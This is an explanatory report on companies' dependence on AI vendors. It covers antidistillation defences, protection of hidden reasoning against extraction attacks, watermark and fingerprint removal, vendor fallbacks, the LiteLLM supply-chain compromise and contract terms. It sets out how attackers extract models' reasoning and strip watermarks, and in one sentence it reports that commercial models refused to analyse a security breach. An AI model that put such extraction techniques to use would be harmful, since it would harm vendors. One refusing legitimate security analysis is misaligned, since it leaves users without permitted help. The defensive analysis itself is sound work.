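Allouah and colleagues also designed a cheaper protection, called product of experts. It mixes the vendor's model with a small proxy, a weak model that stands in for the copier's student:

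p(released) ∝ p(vendor's model)^(1−γ) × p(proxy)^γ

Suppose the vendor's model gives "refuse" an 80% probability and "pay" 20%, while the proxy gives the reverse. With γ = 0.65, one of the settings tested, the released model would choose "refuse" only 40% of the time. This hides the better model's advantage from both copiers and paying customers.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they found:

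| Protection | Protected model's own score | Copy by a naive copier | Copy by an adaptive copier | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling appears to lower a copy's score by 23 points when the copier is naive, but lowers it by only 5 when the copier adapts. It lowers the model's score for honest users by about 5 points too, and they wait nearly three times as long for answers. The pattern was similar on harder problems, though all the copies were poor. A copy of the unprotected model scored 15%, and both protections cut this to 9% for a naive copier and 13% for an adaptive one.

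These were small models, and a real copier could do more than change the weights, such as asking further questions or rewriting the answers. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) found that a protection that changes the style of the answers still worked after a program called DIPPER had paraphrased them, but DIPPER is old and weak by current standards. In *DOGe* (2025), Li, Tan and colleagues retrained only a model's final layer and reported that copies became catastrophically worse while the model itself stayed as accurate as before. But Allouah and colleagues point out that this method has not been tested against a copier that adapts to it either.

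Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues argue in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) that a defence against distillation can be judged only once someone specifies what the copier can do, including how many queries and how much data they can use and which parts of the service they can reach. One experiment varied only whether the copier could write the beginning of the model's reply.

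An ordinary customer of a hosted service can't install these protections, because they change how the model chooses its words. The invented insurer could install them only if it ran its own model, and the protection wouldn't be worth the lost accuracy. If accuracy on claims fell by five percentage points, as accuracy on school mathematics did, the assistant would produce about 50 more wrong drafts a day.

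### Keeping the hidden reasoning hidden

Vendors have put much of their effort into protecting hidden reasoning. On 20 November, OpenAI published the results of its own tests, which are described in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). Six attacking models tried to extract the reasoning, using only the information an outside user would have and changing tactics according to the replies. They extracted the reasoning behind earlier questions 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra, as first protected in September, and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra. For the reasoning behind the current question, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. OpenAI changed the model and the safeguards together, so the tests don't isolate the effect of either.

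OpenAI trained the model to refuse such requests and put filters on both questions and answers. The filters also check text the model sends to outside tools, where reasoning might leak. The service now ties each encrypted block of reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and discards the block if anyone edits an earlier message.

Even at a success rate of 0.2%, a persistent copier can get some requests through. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests on two days in July. If the success rates from the test applied to them, about 8,600 would have succeeded under the old protection and 32 under the new one.

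Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that copiers now harvest about 90% to 99% less data, but calls the evidence early. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. Anthropic has also given up what it calls meaningful revenue, because copiers were paying customers.

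None of these percentages can be compared directly:

| Source | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang | Mathematics score of a naive copier's finished model | From 67.8% to 31.4% at best |
| Allouah and colleagues | School mathematics score of an adaptive copier's finished model | From 57% to 52% or 49% |
| OpenAI | Attempts that extracted hidden reasoning from earlier questions | From 54.0% to 0.2% |
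| Anthropic | Amount of data that copiers harvested | Down by about 90% to 99% |

Jiang and Allouah and colleagues measured how good the copy was, while OpenAI and Anthropic measured how much protected material the copier got. A copier who gets none can still train on ordinary answers and summaries. In the OpenAI experiment mentioned earlier, student models that had learned from exact reasoning scored 36.0% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, after further training and with the largest computing allowance. Those that had learned from summaries scored 26.2%. With a much smaller allowance, the students trained on summaries did better, scoring 18.0% against 13.6%. 许 reports that Anthropic's figures for a programming test are 80.4% with full reasoning and 71.8% with summaries. Except at the smaller allowance, complete protection of the reasoning would therefore have lowered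 the copiers' scores by about nine or ten points and left them most of the ability.

Anthropic's filters also affect honest customers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that the filters wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, but that a customer can be charged for a blocked request and get no answer. The invented insurer sends about 2,000 requests a day, so it would lose at most two a day if the errors were evenly spread. It could lose more if it often asked the model to explain itself. The rate applies to single requests and does not measure how often Anthropic closes honest customers' accounts. OpenAI's report gives no rate for wrongly blocked requests.

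OpenAI's rule about edited conversations also conflicts with a sensible privacy measure. Suppose the insurer's software deletes a policyholder's bank details from the record before sending the conversation back to the model. The service would treat this as an edit and discard the reasoning that followed. The model would have to redo that reasoning, which takes time and money and can make the answer worse. The insurer can avoid this by removing the details before they ever reach the model.

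O'Shei, who writes about software, objects to hiding the reasoning because customers pay for it and it often gives the first sign that an automated process has gone wrong. The objection is strong when a model acts without supervision. The insurer loses less from hidden reasoning because a human checks every draft.

### Proving that a model is a copy

Watermarks and fingerprints can help an owner prove that someone has copied a model. Li and colleagues compare them to security cameras, which record a theft without preventing it.

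A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's answers. In a common method, a secret rule sorts the possible next words into two halves, and the model slightly favours one half. If a text has T words and g of them are from the favoured half, the evidence for a watermark is:

z = (g − T/2) ÷ √(T/4)

With 250 favoured words out of 400, z is 5, and chance alone would produce a score that high about once in 3.5 million texts. A student model trained on watermarked answers can pick up the same preference for favoured words. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) detected this even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

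However, a copier can remove the watermark. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used two methods. One reworded the answers before training, and the other cancelled out the preference whenever the trained copy ran. The second method removed the watermark and kept what the copy had learned.

A fingerprint is usually a secret question to which the owner has trained the model to give an odd answer. If a suspect's model gives the same answer, it probably came from the owner's model file. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted 24,576 fingerprints in one model, and they persisted after ordinary further training. Later that year, some of the same researchers defeated ten fingerprinting methods with attacks designed for each, while keeping the models useful (Nasery,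 Contente and colleagues, 2025, *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*). A thief who knows how a fingerprint works can therefore often get rid of it.

*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that selects words especially likely to leave a trace in a student model. It gave stronger evidence of copying for the same loss of quality. The attacks that Pan and colleagues used would be a good test of it.

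The hypothetical insurer would need different marks for different thefts. A fingerprint in the adapter could expose someone who stole the file, but it would hardly ever expose a copier who only sent queries, because the copier would not know to ask the secret question. To catch that copier, the answers need a watermark, which only the vendor can add on a hosted service. Neither mark proves wrongdoing. For example, a developer could train on watermarked answers without knowing it, because people often publish AI-written text.

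To fingerprint its adapter, the insurer could add 20 invented claims with impossible product codes to the training examples and give each one of the four possible outcomes at random. A model that wasn't trained on these claims would match about five of the outcomes by chance. The odds against it matching at least 15 are about 260,000 to one. However, the insurer would need to run the claims through the suspect's model, and a rival would be unlikely to allow that. A simpler way to detect a leak is to add records of invented policyholders with working email addresses to the uploaded files, using different ones for each vendor. Any message to one of these addresses would suggest which vendor's copy had leaked.

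### What the invented insurer should do first

The single access key is the most urgent problem, because one careless employee could expose the stored files and shut down the whole assistant. Replacing it with four keys, with daily caps and address restrictions, might take a few days and costs almost nothing.

Next, the insurer should remove the secrets that the vendor doesn't need. Suppose the €6 million is divided equally among the past claims, the adapter and the fraud manual. At a 4% yearly chance of a breach, each accounts for €80,000 of the expected loss. If the insurer has the training file of past claims deleted, it only has to upload the file again the next time the vendor trains the adapter. Moving the rules in the fraud manual to the insurer's own servers takes some programming. These steps would cut the expected loss from €240,000 to about €80,000 a year, a saving nearly nine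 times the €18,000 that the loss model gives for a fallback without the secrets. This estimate of the saving is a little too high, because the adapter could still reveal traces of the claims.

Zero retention and placeholders come next. They protect the details of current policyholders, which the €6 million does not include. The insurer can add the invented claims and policyholders when it next trains the adapter, since it will be preparing the files anyway.

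The adapter is then the main secret left with the vendor, so customer-held keys and protected hardware are worth paying for if the vendor offers them for fine-tuned models. The public chatbot can wait until the insurer has decided what the chatbot must never reveal. Self-hosting comes last because it requires new machines and specialists and would make the adapter safer only if the insurer could improve on the vendor's assumed 4%.

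## Spreading work across several models and vendors

The invented insurer needs another source of drafts to keep its claims assistant running when its vendor stops service, because narrower keys and deleted files only limit what a thief can take. It could arrange the simplest kind of source in a few days, but the most independent kind would take months and require new machines.

### From a second model to one's own machines

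The insurer could start with another model from the same vendor. The account, the contract and the stored documents stay the same, so most of the work is testing. A second model from the same vendor would have been enough for the June suspension of Fable 5, but not for the outage of 3 September.

Buying the same model through another cloud company helps when the vendor's own service breaks, because the output is as good as before and the instructions need no changes. OpenAI's customers have had more clouds to choose from since April 2026, when a new agreement with Microsoft let OpenAI sell its products through other clouds, as Sofi explains in ProMarket. But if the vendor withdraws a model, it disappears from every cloud, and an adapter from one service usually cannot run on another.

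A second vendor on standby covers both cases, if the insurer has tested it. Dividing the daily work between two vendors gives more protection, because if one becomes unavailable, half of the claims continue without a switch. The insurer can also run an open-weight model on its own machines without any vendor's permission.

| Arrangement | Vendor withdraws one model | Vendor's own service fails | Vendor closes the account | Government bans the vendor |
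|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model from the same vendor | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Same model through another cloud | Not covered | Covered if the cloud runs it on separate machines | Perhaps covered | Not covered |
| Second vendor on standby | Covered after a switch | Covered after a switch | Covered after a switch | Covered after a switch |
| Work divided between two vendors | Half continues at once | Half continues at once | Half continues at once | Half continues at once |
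| Open-weight model on own machines | Covered after a switch | Covered after a switch | Covered after a switch | Covered after a switch |

The table applies only if the two sources do not fail from a shared cause. It also leaves out secrecy, which weakens with each additional vendor that holds the same secrets.

Dividing work between vendors can lead to customers being treated inconsistently. On the invented insurer's 800 test claims, the assistant and the second vendor's model reach different decisions on 76. At a thousand claims a day, about 95 policyholders each day would get a different draft depending on which vendor received their claim. Sending all motor claims to one vendor and all home claims to the other would at least treat two neighbours with burst pipes alike.

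### Keeping everything else outside the model

A second vendor is of little use if the software around the model works only with the first. Satya Nadella proposed a test for this in an essay of 14 June, which climateerinvest's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026) reproduces in part. Under his test, a company should be able to change its "generalist" model without losing the "company veteran" expertise it has built up.

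On an earnings call in July, Nadella described a design in which the customer keeps the harness, the software that assembles requests, runs tools and checks answers, separate from the model (Microsoft (2026)). The harness also stores the memory and context, so "any given model at any given time is swappable". Nadella cited the break-in at Hugging Face, where commercial models refused to analyse the attack, as a reason not to depend on one model. His colleague Suleyman (2026), in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve*, advises businesses to assume that any model could disappear because of a security incident, a policy dispute or a geopolitical shift.

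Over the months, the hypothetical insurer's staff have added phrases to the instructions to correct one model's tendencies, and another model may follow those phrases too literally. The insurer should keep its business rules, such as how to treat water damage, in one file and the model-specific phrasing in another, so that only the phrasing needs rewriting for another model.

The tool software already runs on the insurer's servers, but vendors format tool requests differently, so it needs a small translator for each vendor. The reference documents need a new index, because many search systems compare passages as lists of numbers, and those numbers are incompatible between vendors. Encrypted reasoning cannot move to another vendor, so a half-finished claim has to start again. The tests should record the right decision, not the current model's wording, or other models will fail them even when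 they decide correctly.

State of AI's *Microsoft Is Reducing Its Dependence on Frontier Models* (2026) reports that Nadella has also suggested a stricter standard, which is that a company's test results should keep improving even after it removes any one model. Suleyman's evidence is about cost and quality. In Microsoft's security product, a small in-house model handles up to 90% of tasks and GPT-5.4 takes the hardest 10%. The combination beat Mythos by 12 percentage points on a hacking benchmark at half the cost. That is a good argument for mixing models, but the figures don't show how well the product would handle the hardest tasks if GPT-5.4 became unavailable.

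Sofi mainly objects that the design moves the dependence instead of removing it. If models become interchangeable, vendors lose the power to charge more for them, and customers depend more on the cloud that holds their data and harness. Microsoft sells that cloud, and together with Amazon and Google it has about 63% of the cloud market. One of Nadella's own examples, the clothing company Levi Strauss, uses OpenAI and Anthropic models through Microsoft's platform, so a failure of that platform could cut off both.

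Sofi still thinks the advice is worth following, and would extend it to the cloud by keeping data in portable formats and using few services that only one provider offers. The invented insurer is well placed to do this because its tools and original documents are on its own servers.

### Why the fine-tuned model stays behind

The adapter is the one part the insurer cannot move. Even if the vendor let the insurer download it, it would work only with the base model it came from. Another base model may have blocks of a different size, so the adapter's correction would not fit. Even if the sizes match, numbers in the same position have different functions in the two models, so using the adapter would be like applying one book's list of corrections to the same pages of another.

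The insurer would have to train a new adapter on its 40,000 past claims. If each claim has 8,000 tokens, training goes through them three times, and the second vendor charges €10 per million tokens, the training would use 960 million tokens and cost €9,600. Staff would then need some weeks to adjust the settings and test the result.

The insurer should leave recent letters drafted by the vendor's model out of the adapter's training data, because the vendor's rules prohibit distillation. Human handlers wrote the 40,000 original decisions, so the rules don't apply to those. But uploading them would give thieves a second place to steal them from, so the insurer decides to run its fallback without an adapter.

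### Choosing a candidate from public scores

Before an insurer can send test claims to a new vendor, it has to complete security checks and agree on how the vendor will handle the data. Few companies could do that for 20 candidates. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, offers a way to make a shortlist first. Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, combined public results from 452 benchmarks for 288 models. He sorted the benchmarks by type of work, such as processing information or checking compliance with standards, and gave each one a weight:

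weight = discrimination × coverage × recency

Discrimination measures how far apart the ten best recent models score, coverage is the share of recent models with a result, and recency reflects how new those models are. Each runs from 0 to 1. A benchmark with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of only 0.054, because few models have been tested on it and most of those are old.

The method then compares models in pairs, as chess ratings do:

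change in rating = 32 × weight × (result − expected result)

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If two models have equal ratings, the expected result is 0.5, so a win on a benchmark with a weight of 0.5 raises the winner by 8 points. Finally, Hudson rescales the ratings to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

To find a fallback, a company looks for another vendor's highest-rated model for the relevant work and checks how far its rating falls below the current model's. Hudson points out that losing 2 points is very different from losing 10, though these numbers are illustrations and he did not measure the quality lost when a company switched. A 10-point gap is large, since it equals one standard deviation among all the models. A 2-point gap may mean nothing, because the ratings of established models can move by nearly that much when new results arrive.

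The ratings also don't measure how many more wrong drafts the insurer should expect, because a model that wins by 0.1 percentage points gets the same credit as one that wins by 20. Many scores come from the vendors, and the categories describe banking, with little direct evidence on compliance work and none on burst pipes. Hudson accepts most of these limits and recommends the ratings only for screening. They are good enough to cut 20 candidates to three, which the insurer can then vet and test on its own claims. They can also show that only one vendor's models are good enough for a task, which leaves the insurer without a fallback.

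### A switching exercise

Suppose the invented insurer has picked the second vendor's model that decided 720 of the 800 test claims correctly, against the assistant's 736. The insurer runs each claim five times, because a model with a good average can still behave erratically. Microsoft found this when it tested 18 models with ThinkingBox, a system that checks the records an AI agent leaves behind. The models ranked differently on average success than on repeatable success. One model passed only 38 of 507 tasks on all 20 attempts, which rose to 107 tasks after further training.

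A model with a 90% chance of being right on each claim gets only 59% of claims right in all five runs (0.9⁵). Another model might get the same 90% of claims right every time. Both average 90%, but handlers can learn the consistent model's weaknesses.

The test set cannot reveal whether the switch itself works. At ten o'clock on a Tuesday, a manager therefore disables the main vendor's key without warning the engineers on duty. Handlers still approve every draft, so the risk to policyholders is small. These are the pass marks, with invented results:

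| Check | Pass mark | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions on 800 test claims | At least 704 | 718 | 721 |
| Claims needing an investigator that the model recognises, out of 100 | At least 85 | 81 | 88 |
| Test claims with the same decision in all five runs | At least 720 | 731 | 735 |
| Claims handled per hour | At least 125 | 40 | 190 |
| Time until the fallback handles all new claims | At most 2 hours | 5 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 35 minutes |
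| Payments proposed twice | None | 3 | None |

The insurer set the pass mark at 704 to allow for luck. A model whose true accuracy is 90% would fail about 3% of the time, while one at 86% would pass about 6% of the time. The separate mark for investigators matters because a good total can hide a dangerous weakness, as Hudson also warns.

In the first exercise, the second vendor's standard usage limit allowed only 40 claims an hour. With 125 arriving, the queue grew by 85 an hour until the vendor raised the limit. The vendor's model also missed signs of fraud that the adapter had learned from past claims. Three claims were in progress when the key stopped working, and both models proposed payments for them.

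Before the second exercise, the insurer agreed on a higher limit, moved more fraud rules into its own software, and gave every payment a number that the payment system accepts only once. It now also sends the second vendor copies of 20 claims a day. That costs €2, reveals a broken connection within hours, and keeps the account from looking suspicious when traffic jumps.

Nobody appears to have surveyed how many companies could pass such an exercise. Microsoft reported that the number of customers building with several vendors' models had risen fivefold since January 2026, but gave no starting number. Those customers may use each vendor for different work, in which case no vendor is a fallback for another. Trout and colleagues believe that most application developers have a working backup, but they also gave no figures.

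A two-hour switch is fast enough for an 18-day suspension. Many ordinary outages are over by then, so only an automatic switch would help.

### Gateways

A gateway, which is software between an organisation's applications and several vendors' models, makes that possible. The claims program sends each request to the gateway in one standard format, and the gateway translates it for the chosen vendor, attaches that vendor's key, and returns the answer. If, say, five of the last 20 requests have failed, the gateway sends new ones to the fallback. It can also record costs and enforce spending caps.

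Every request now passes through the gateway, which can also fail. Suppose each vendor is down 0.6% of the time, or about 53 hours a year, and a fifth of that downtime has causes that affect both vendors. Both would then be down together for about 11 hours a year. If the gateway is down 0.1% of the time, it adds almost 9 hours. The insurer would then have about 20 hours of downtime a year instead of the 53 it would have with one vendor, but nearly half of those 20 hours would come from the gateway.

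The more serious danger is theft, because the gateway needs a working key for every vendor.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, gets about 3.4 million downloads a day, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026), though many of those come from automated systems. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two doctored versions of it on PyPI, the public site where programmers get Python software.

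The attackers got in by first compromising Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their software for flaws. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, name three causes in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). Their system installed Trivy without fixing an exact version, so it could pick up the compromised one. All the steps of building and publishing LiteLLM shared one environment. That environment also held long-lived passwords for publishing new versions, which the compromised scanner could read.

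PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that the malicious code ran on installation. It searched the machine for cloud and database passwords, server login keys and environment variables, which are settings where programs commonly keep their access keys. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own (LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026)). *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) notes that the attacker had compromised one package and "got the keys to everything". On a machine that ran the gateway, the environment variables could include the keys for every AI vendor the organisation used.

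LiteLLM says the doctored versions were available for about 40 minutes, while Snyk says about three hours. At the usual rate, LiteLLM would have been downloaded roughly 94,000 times in the shorter period or 425,000 times in the longer one, but many of those downloads would have been of older, safe versions. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed it between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems, and this longer window is the safer one to assume.

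People who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made image were not affected, because it specifies exact versions of its components. Some people at risk may not have known they had LiteLLM, since other AI tools can install it automatically.

Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, was one of the victims. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to its contractors on 25 June, says the malware let an intruder into some of its systems between 24 and 30 March. The intruder downloaded personal information. Mercor says it detected the activity quickly, but by its own dates the intruder had access for up to a week. The notice calls LiteLLM a code scanning tool, which better describes Trivy.

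It is less clear who ended up with the data. WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) FBI Warns of TeamPCP Software Supply Chain Compromises* (2026) reports that the FBI attributes the changes to LiteLLM and Trivy to a criminal group called TeamPCP. But another group, Lapsus$, claimed to hold hundreds of gigabytes from Mercor (The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM*). OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) reports that Meta stopped working with Mercor after the breach. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports that contractors filed at least seven class actions. Both OECD entries are AI-written summaries, so they are weaker evidence than Mercor's own notice.

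The outsiders who reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in April reportedly used information from a data leak at Mercor, and the timing suggests it was this one.

CloudSEK's *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026) estimates that TeamPCP's campaign may have exposed more than 2,500 organisations. That figure covers all the tools the group altered, and CloudSEK warns that exposure does not prove the malicious code ran. Mercor has not disclosed which passwords the intruder used, so its case does not prove anyone stole AI vendors' keys from a gateway.

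Even so, a gateway can endanger its users. If the invented insurer had installed a doctored version on its gateway, the thief would have had the keys to both vendors. The insurer would have had to cancel all those keys on the same day, and the assistant would have stopped even though both vendors were working normally.

### Guarding the keys

The insurer can avoid most of this by specifying the exact version of each component and checking the file's digital fingerprint before installing it. It can also wait a week before adopting a new release, which would have been long enough in this case because PyPI removed the doctored versions within hours. Waiting also delays security fixes, so someone has to be able to approve urgent ones sooner.

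The gateway only needs to contact the vendors and the insurer's own servers. A firewall that blocks all other destinations would have stopped the LiteLLM malware from sending the data it collected to that unfamiliar address. This measure is cheap and also works against undiscovered malware.

The gateway's keys should have daily caps and no access to stored files, like the drafting key described earlier. The insurer should keep a spare key for the second vendor outside the gateway, and a tested way to send claims directly to that vendor, so staff can switch by hand if the gateway fails or leaks its keys. The FBI asks victims to keep their logs and a list of the passwords that may have leaked. A company that already knows which keys each machine holds can make that list more easily.

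A gateway run by an outside company saves the insurer this work, but that company sees every claim and becomes another vendor to depend on.

### Open-weight fallbacks in late 2026

An open-weight model offers the most independence. In *The case for keeping your AI options open* (Dunham, 2026), Michael Pelosi of the AI company Cohere argues that an organisation should itself control "the off switch", and cites the June suspension as the reason. Cohere competes with the largest vendors and would benefit if customers agreed, but the June order supports his point.

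The best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones. Hudson found that the gap narrowed substantially between January 2023 and June 2026 in decision-making and computer work, and that open-weight models were competitive or ahead in several banking categories. For a fallback, the gap matters less than whether the model passes the insurer's own tests. A model that was among the best a year ago may be good enough to draft letters about burst pipes for 18 days.

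With an open-weight model, the insurer can also keep the adapter file and use it wherever the same base model runs. Several hosting companies may offer that model, so the insurer could leave one without retraining the adapter. If it ran the model on its own machines instead, it would have to guard the adapter itself.

Running costs are the main obstacle. The 140-gigabyte model described earlier, together with the claims it is processing, might need four 80-gigabyte graphics chips. At €2.50 an hour per chip, renting them all year would cost €87,600, compared with about €25,000 for the vendor's model at €100 a working day. Renting them only during an 18-day cut-off would cost €4,320, but they might not be available, especially if many other customers lost the same vendor that day. Microsoft's finance chief said in July that demand for computing still exceeded supply.

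Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. If the insurer runs one on its own machines, no claims data goes to China, but access to future versions is less certain. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), but exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases. Future open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

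If the final rules keep that exemption, they would not affect a model the insurer has already downloaded, though they could delay its successor. The insurer should therefore save the weights, the licence and the software that runs the model now, rather than rely on being able to download them during a crisis. It could also test a European model. Microsoft announced in July that customers will be able to run models from the French company Mistral in environments they control, even without an outside connection.

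### What a second vendor costs

These are assumed yearly costs for the invented insurer's standby arrangement, without an adapter or its own machines:

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Two switching exercises, each with four people for two days | €8,500 |
| Keeping a second set of instructions and tool formats working | €5,000 |
| Vetting the second vendor and reviewing it each year | €5,000 |
| Losing a 10% discount for giving one vendor all its work | €2,500 |
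| Sending copies of 20 claims a day | €500 |
| Total | €21,500 |

The model's price hardly matters here, because most of the money is spent on people. It would matter more to a software company that spends €10 million a year on models, since losing the same discount would cost it €1 million.

The total is slightly more than the average saving from such a fallback, which is €18,000 a year in the loss model. Savings during rare long cut-offs would cover the cost of the second vendor only if a day without the assistant cost about €120,000 instead of €100,000, or if cut-offs were a little more frequent than assumed. Savings during short outages could make up the difference if the gateway switches automatically, and the wish to avoid a single bill of €1.8 million could also justify the extra cost. The case for a second vendor is reasonable but not overwhelming, even for a system that handles a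 thousand claims a day.

The case for a fallback is much weaker for less important work. Suppose 300 of the insurer's office staff use a chatbot for emails and meeting notes, and it saves each of them ten minutes a day. At €40 an hour, a day without it costs €2,000, so an 18-day cut-off would cost €36,000. If the yearly chance of a cut-off is 2%, the expected loss is €720 a year. A fallback with its own vetting and exercises would cost more than that. The staff can write their own emails for a while, and keeping to one vendor means fewer companies hold the insurer's correspondence.

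Another model from the same vendor lies between these cases. It needs no new contract or vetting, and five runs of the test set cost €400. The insurer should have such a model ready for the claims assistant, even if it never signs up a second vendor.

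## Contract terms and regulators' rules on dependence

A customer can prepare a fallback or limit what an access key can do on its own. For other protections, such as prompt notice of a theft or time to move before a service ends, it needs a law or a promise from the vendor. Vendors' standard contracts contain some of these promises, and financial regulators in the EU and the UK require more.

### The vendors' standard terms

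The invented insurer accepted its vendor's standard terms by clicking a button. Such terms deal fairly well with training on customers' data. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer owns the model's answers, and Anthropic may not train models on them or on the text the customer sends. OpenAI promises nearly the same in its services agreement, but may use the content to improve its services if the customer explicitly agrees.

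Google spreads its terms over several documents. A 2025 version of the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* limits Google's use of uploaded fine-tuning examples to fine-tuning, but lets it keep them to retrain the customer's model when the base model changes. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms, recorded new Google Cloud wording on suspension and termination in September. SaaSGuard (2026) reports a limit on Google's liability, but it is an automated review and therefore a weaker source.

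| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on customers' content | Forbidden | Only with explicit consent | Fine-tuning examples serve only for fine-tuning |
| Deletion | Promptly on request, except backups and legal duties | Within 30 days after the agreement ends, except legal duties | Fine-tuning examples go when the customer deletes the tuned model |
| Reasons for suspension | Security risk, rule-breaking, a legal ban, a material rise in costs, or a cut-off by one of Anthropic's own suppliers | Security emergency, rule-breaking or a legal duty | Include late payment and, with some payment methods, a risk of non-payment |
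| Notice before the vendor ends the contract | 30 days, or none if the law forbids the service | 30 days to correct a breach | 30 days to correct a breach, or none if Google judges that nothing can correct it |
| Limit on what the vendor pays | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |

The OpenAI entries follow the May 2025 version of its business terms. The current version dates from 1 January 2026 and has the same wording on ownership and excluded damages, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms*.

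Anthropic can suspend a customer that has done nothing wrong, for instance because a supplier has cut Anthropic off. It promises only reasonable efforts to give notice and accepts no liability for the consequences. OpenAI has fewer grounds for suspension and promises to try to limit a suspension to what a security emergency requires.

The ownership clauses in these contracts do not clearly cover the adapter, because it is neither text the insurer sent nor an answer the model gave. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms also give customers no right to download one. A 2024 Google clause, reproduced in *Googleの利用規約(AI/MLサービス)*, gave customers "sole access" to their fine-tuned models. Such a clause would stop the insurer's competitors from accessing its model, but would not let the insurer take the model to another vendor.

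Customers also get little protection when a vendor retires a model. OpenAI has to tell a customer if an update materially reduces what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to give 30 days' notice of leaving, but the insurer could not insist on keeping the old model. In an older contract, from 2021, Google promised 12 months' notice before discontinuing a cloud service, unless it offered a materially similar replacement. A newer model might well count as similar, even though the insurer's adapter would not work with it.

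OpenAI (2025) promises in its data processing addendum to notify customers "without undue delay" after it learns of a breach, but only if the breach involves personal data. The clause would apply if a thief copied the insurer's request logs, but not if they copied only the fraud manual, which names no policyholders. The insurer should therefore ask to be notified, within a fixed number of hours, of any unauthorised access to its files.

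The same addendum covers subcontractors, which matters because several of the intrusions described earlier began at a supplier. OpenAI may announce a new subcontractor in a blog post, though customers can sign up for email notices. Customers have 30 days to object. If the two sides cannot agree, either may end the affected services, so a customer that objects needs to be ready to do without them.

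If Anthropic sells substantially all of its business, its contract terms let it transfer a customer's contract to the buyer without the customer's consent. An insurer therefore could not block a transfer to a buyer it distrusted.

### Why damages cover so little

The liability limit depends on how much the customer pays, regardless of how much it could lose. The hypothetical insurer spends about €25,000 a year on its vendor's model, so it could normally recover no more than that, or about 0.4% of its loss if a thief took secrets worth €6 million. It would recover nothing under Anthropic's suspension clause for the 18-day cut-off that costs it €1.8 million.

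OpenAI's agreement is more generous on lost profits, which it excludes unless OpenAI has broken its promises on security or confidentiality. However, the limit of 12 months' fees still applies unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. The insurer could therefore claim lost profits and still receive no more than about €25,000. Both vendors make an exception for copyright and similar claims by third parties, which they agree to defend.

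Vendors have a good reason for these limits. If one breach cost 10,000 customers €6 million each, full compensation would come to €60 billion. A promise to pay that much would be worth little, because the vendor might go bankrupt first.

### What a small customer can obtain

Large buyers can get different terms. American federal agencies, for example, buy under a version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* adapted for government purchasing. A customer that pays €25,000 a year has much less influence, but without negotiating it can still choose a product whose terms forbid the vendor from training on its data, shorten the data retention period where the settings allow, sign up for updates about subcontractors, and ask OpenAI once a year for its latest security audit.

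With some effort, the customer may get a named security contact, a deadline for breach notices and a few months' help when it leaves, particularly if the vendor has already agreed to these terms for other customers. It will probably not get compensation in proportion to its losses, or a copy of its adapter. This ranking is a judgement based on published terms, since negotiated contracts are mostly secret.

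Another document can also override a negotiated clause. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November, take precedence over a customer's main agreement if the two conflict. A customer that obtains a special promise should have OpenAI state in writing that the promise overrides the service terms. The service terms also offer no assurance that content is secure in beta services (features still being tested), so the insurer should keep real claims out of them.

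### The EU's rules for financial firms

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. It covers information and communication technology in general. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) explains that an AI system that supports a financial service falls under DORA like any other software.

Three of its articles deal with dependence. Article 28 requires a financial firm to keep a register of its technology contracts. For services that support a "critical or important" function, the firm must also have, and test, an exit plan that names alternatives. A function is critical or important if its failure would seriously damage the firm's finances or interrupt its services. Claims handling would very probably count. The switching exercise described earlier would be part of that test.

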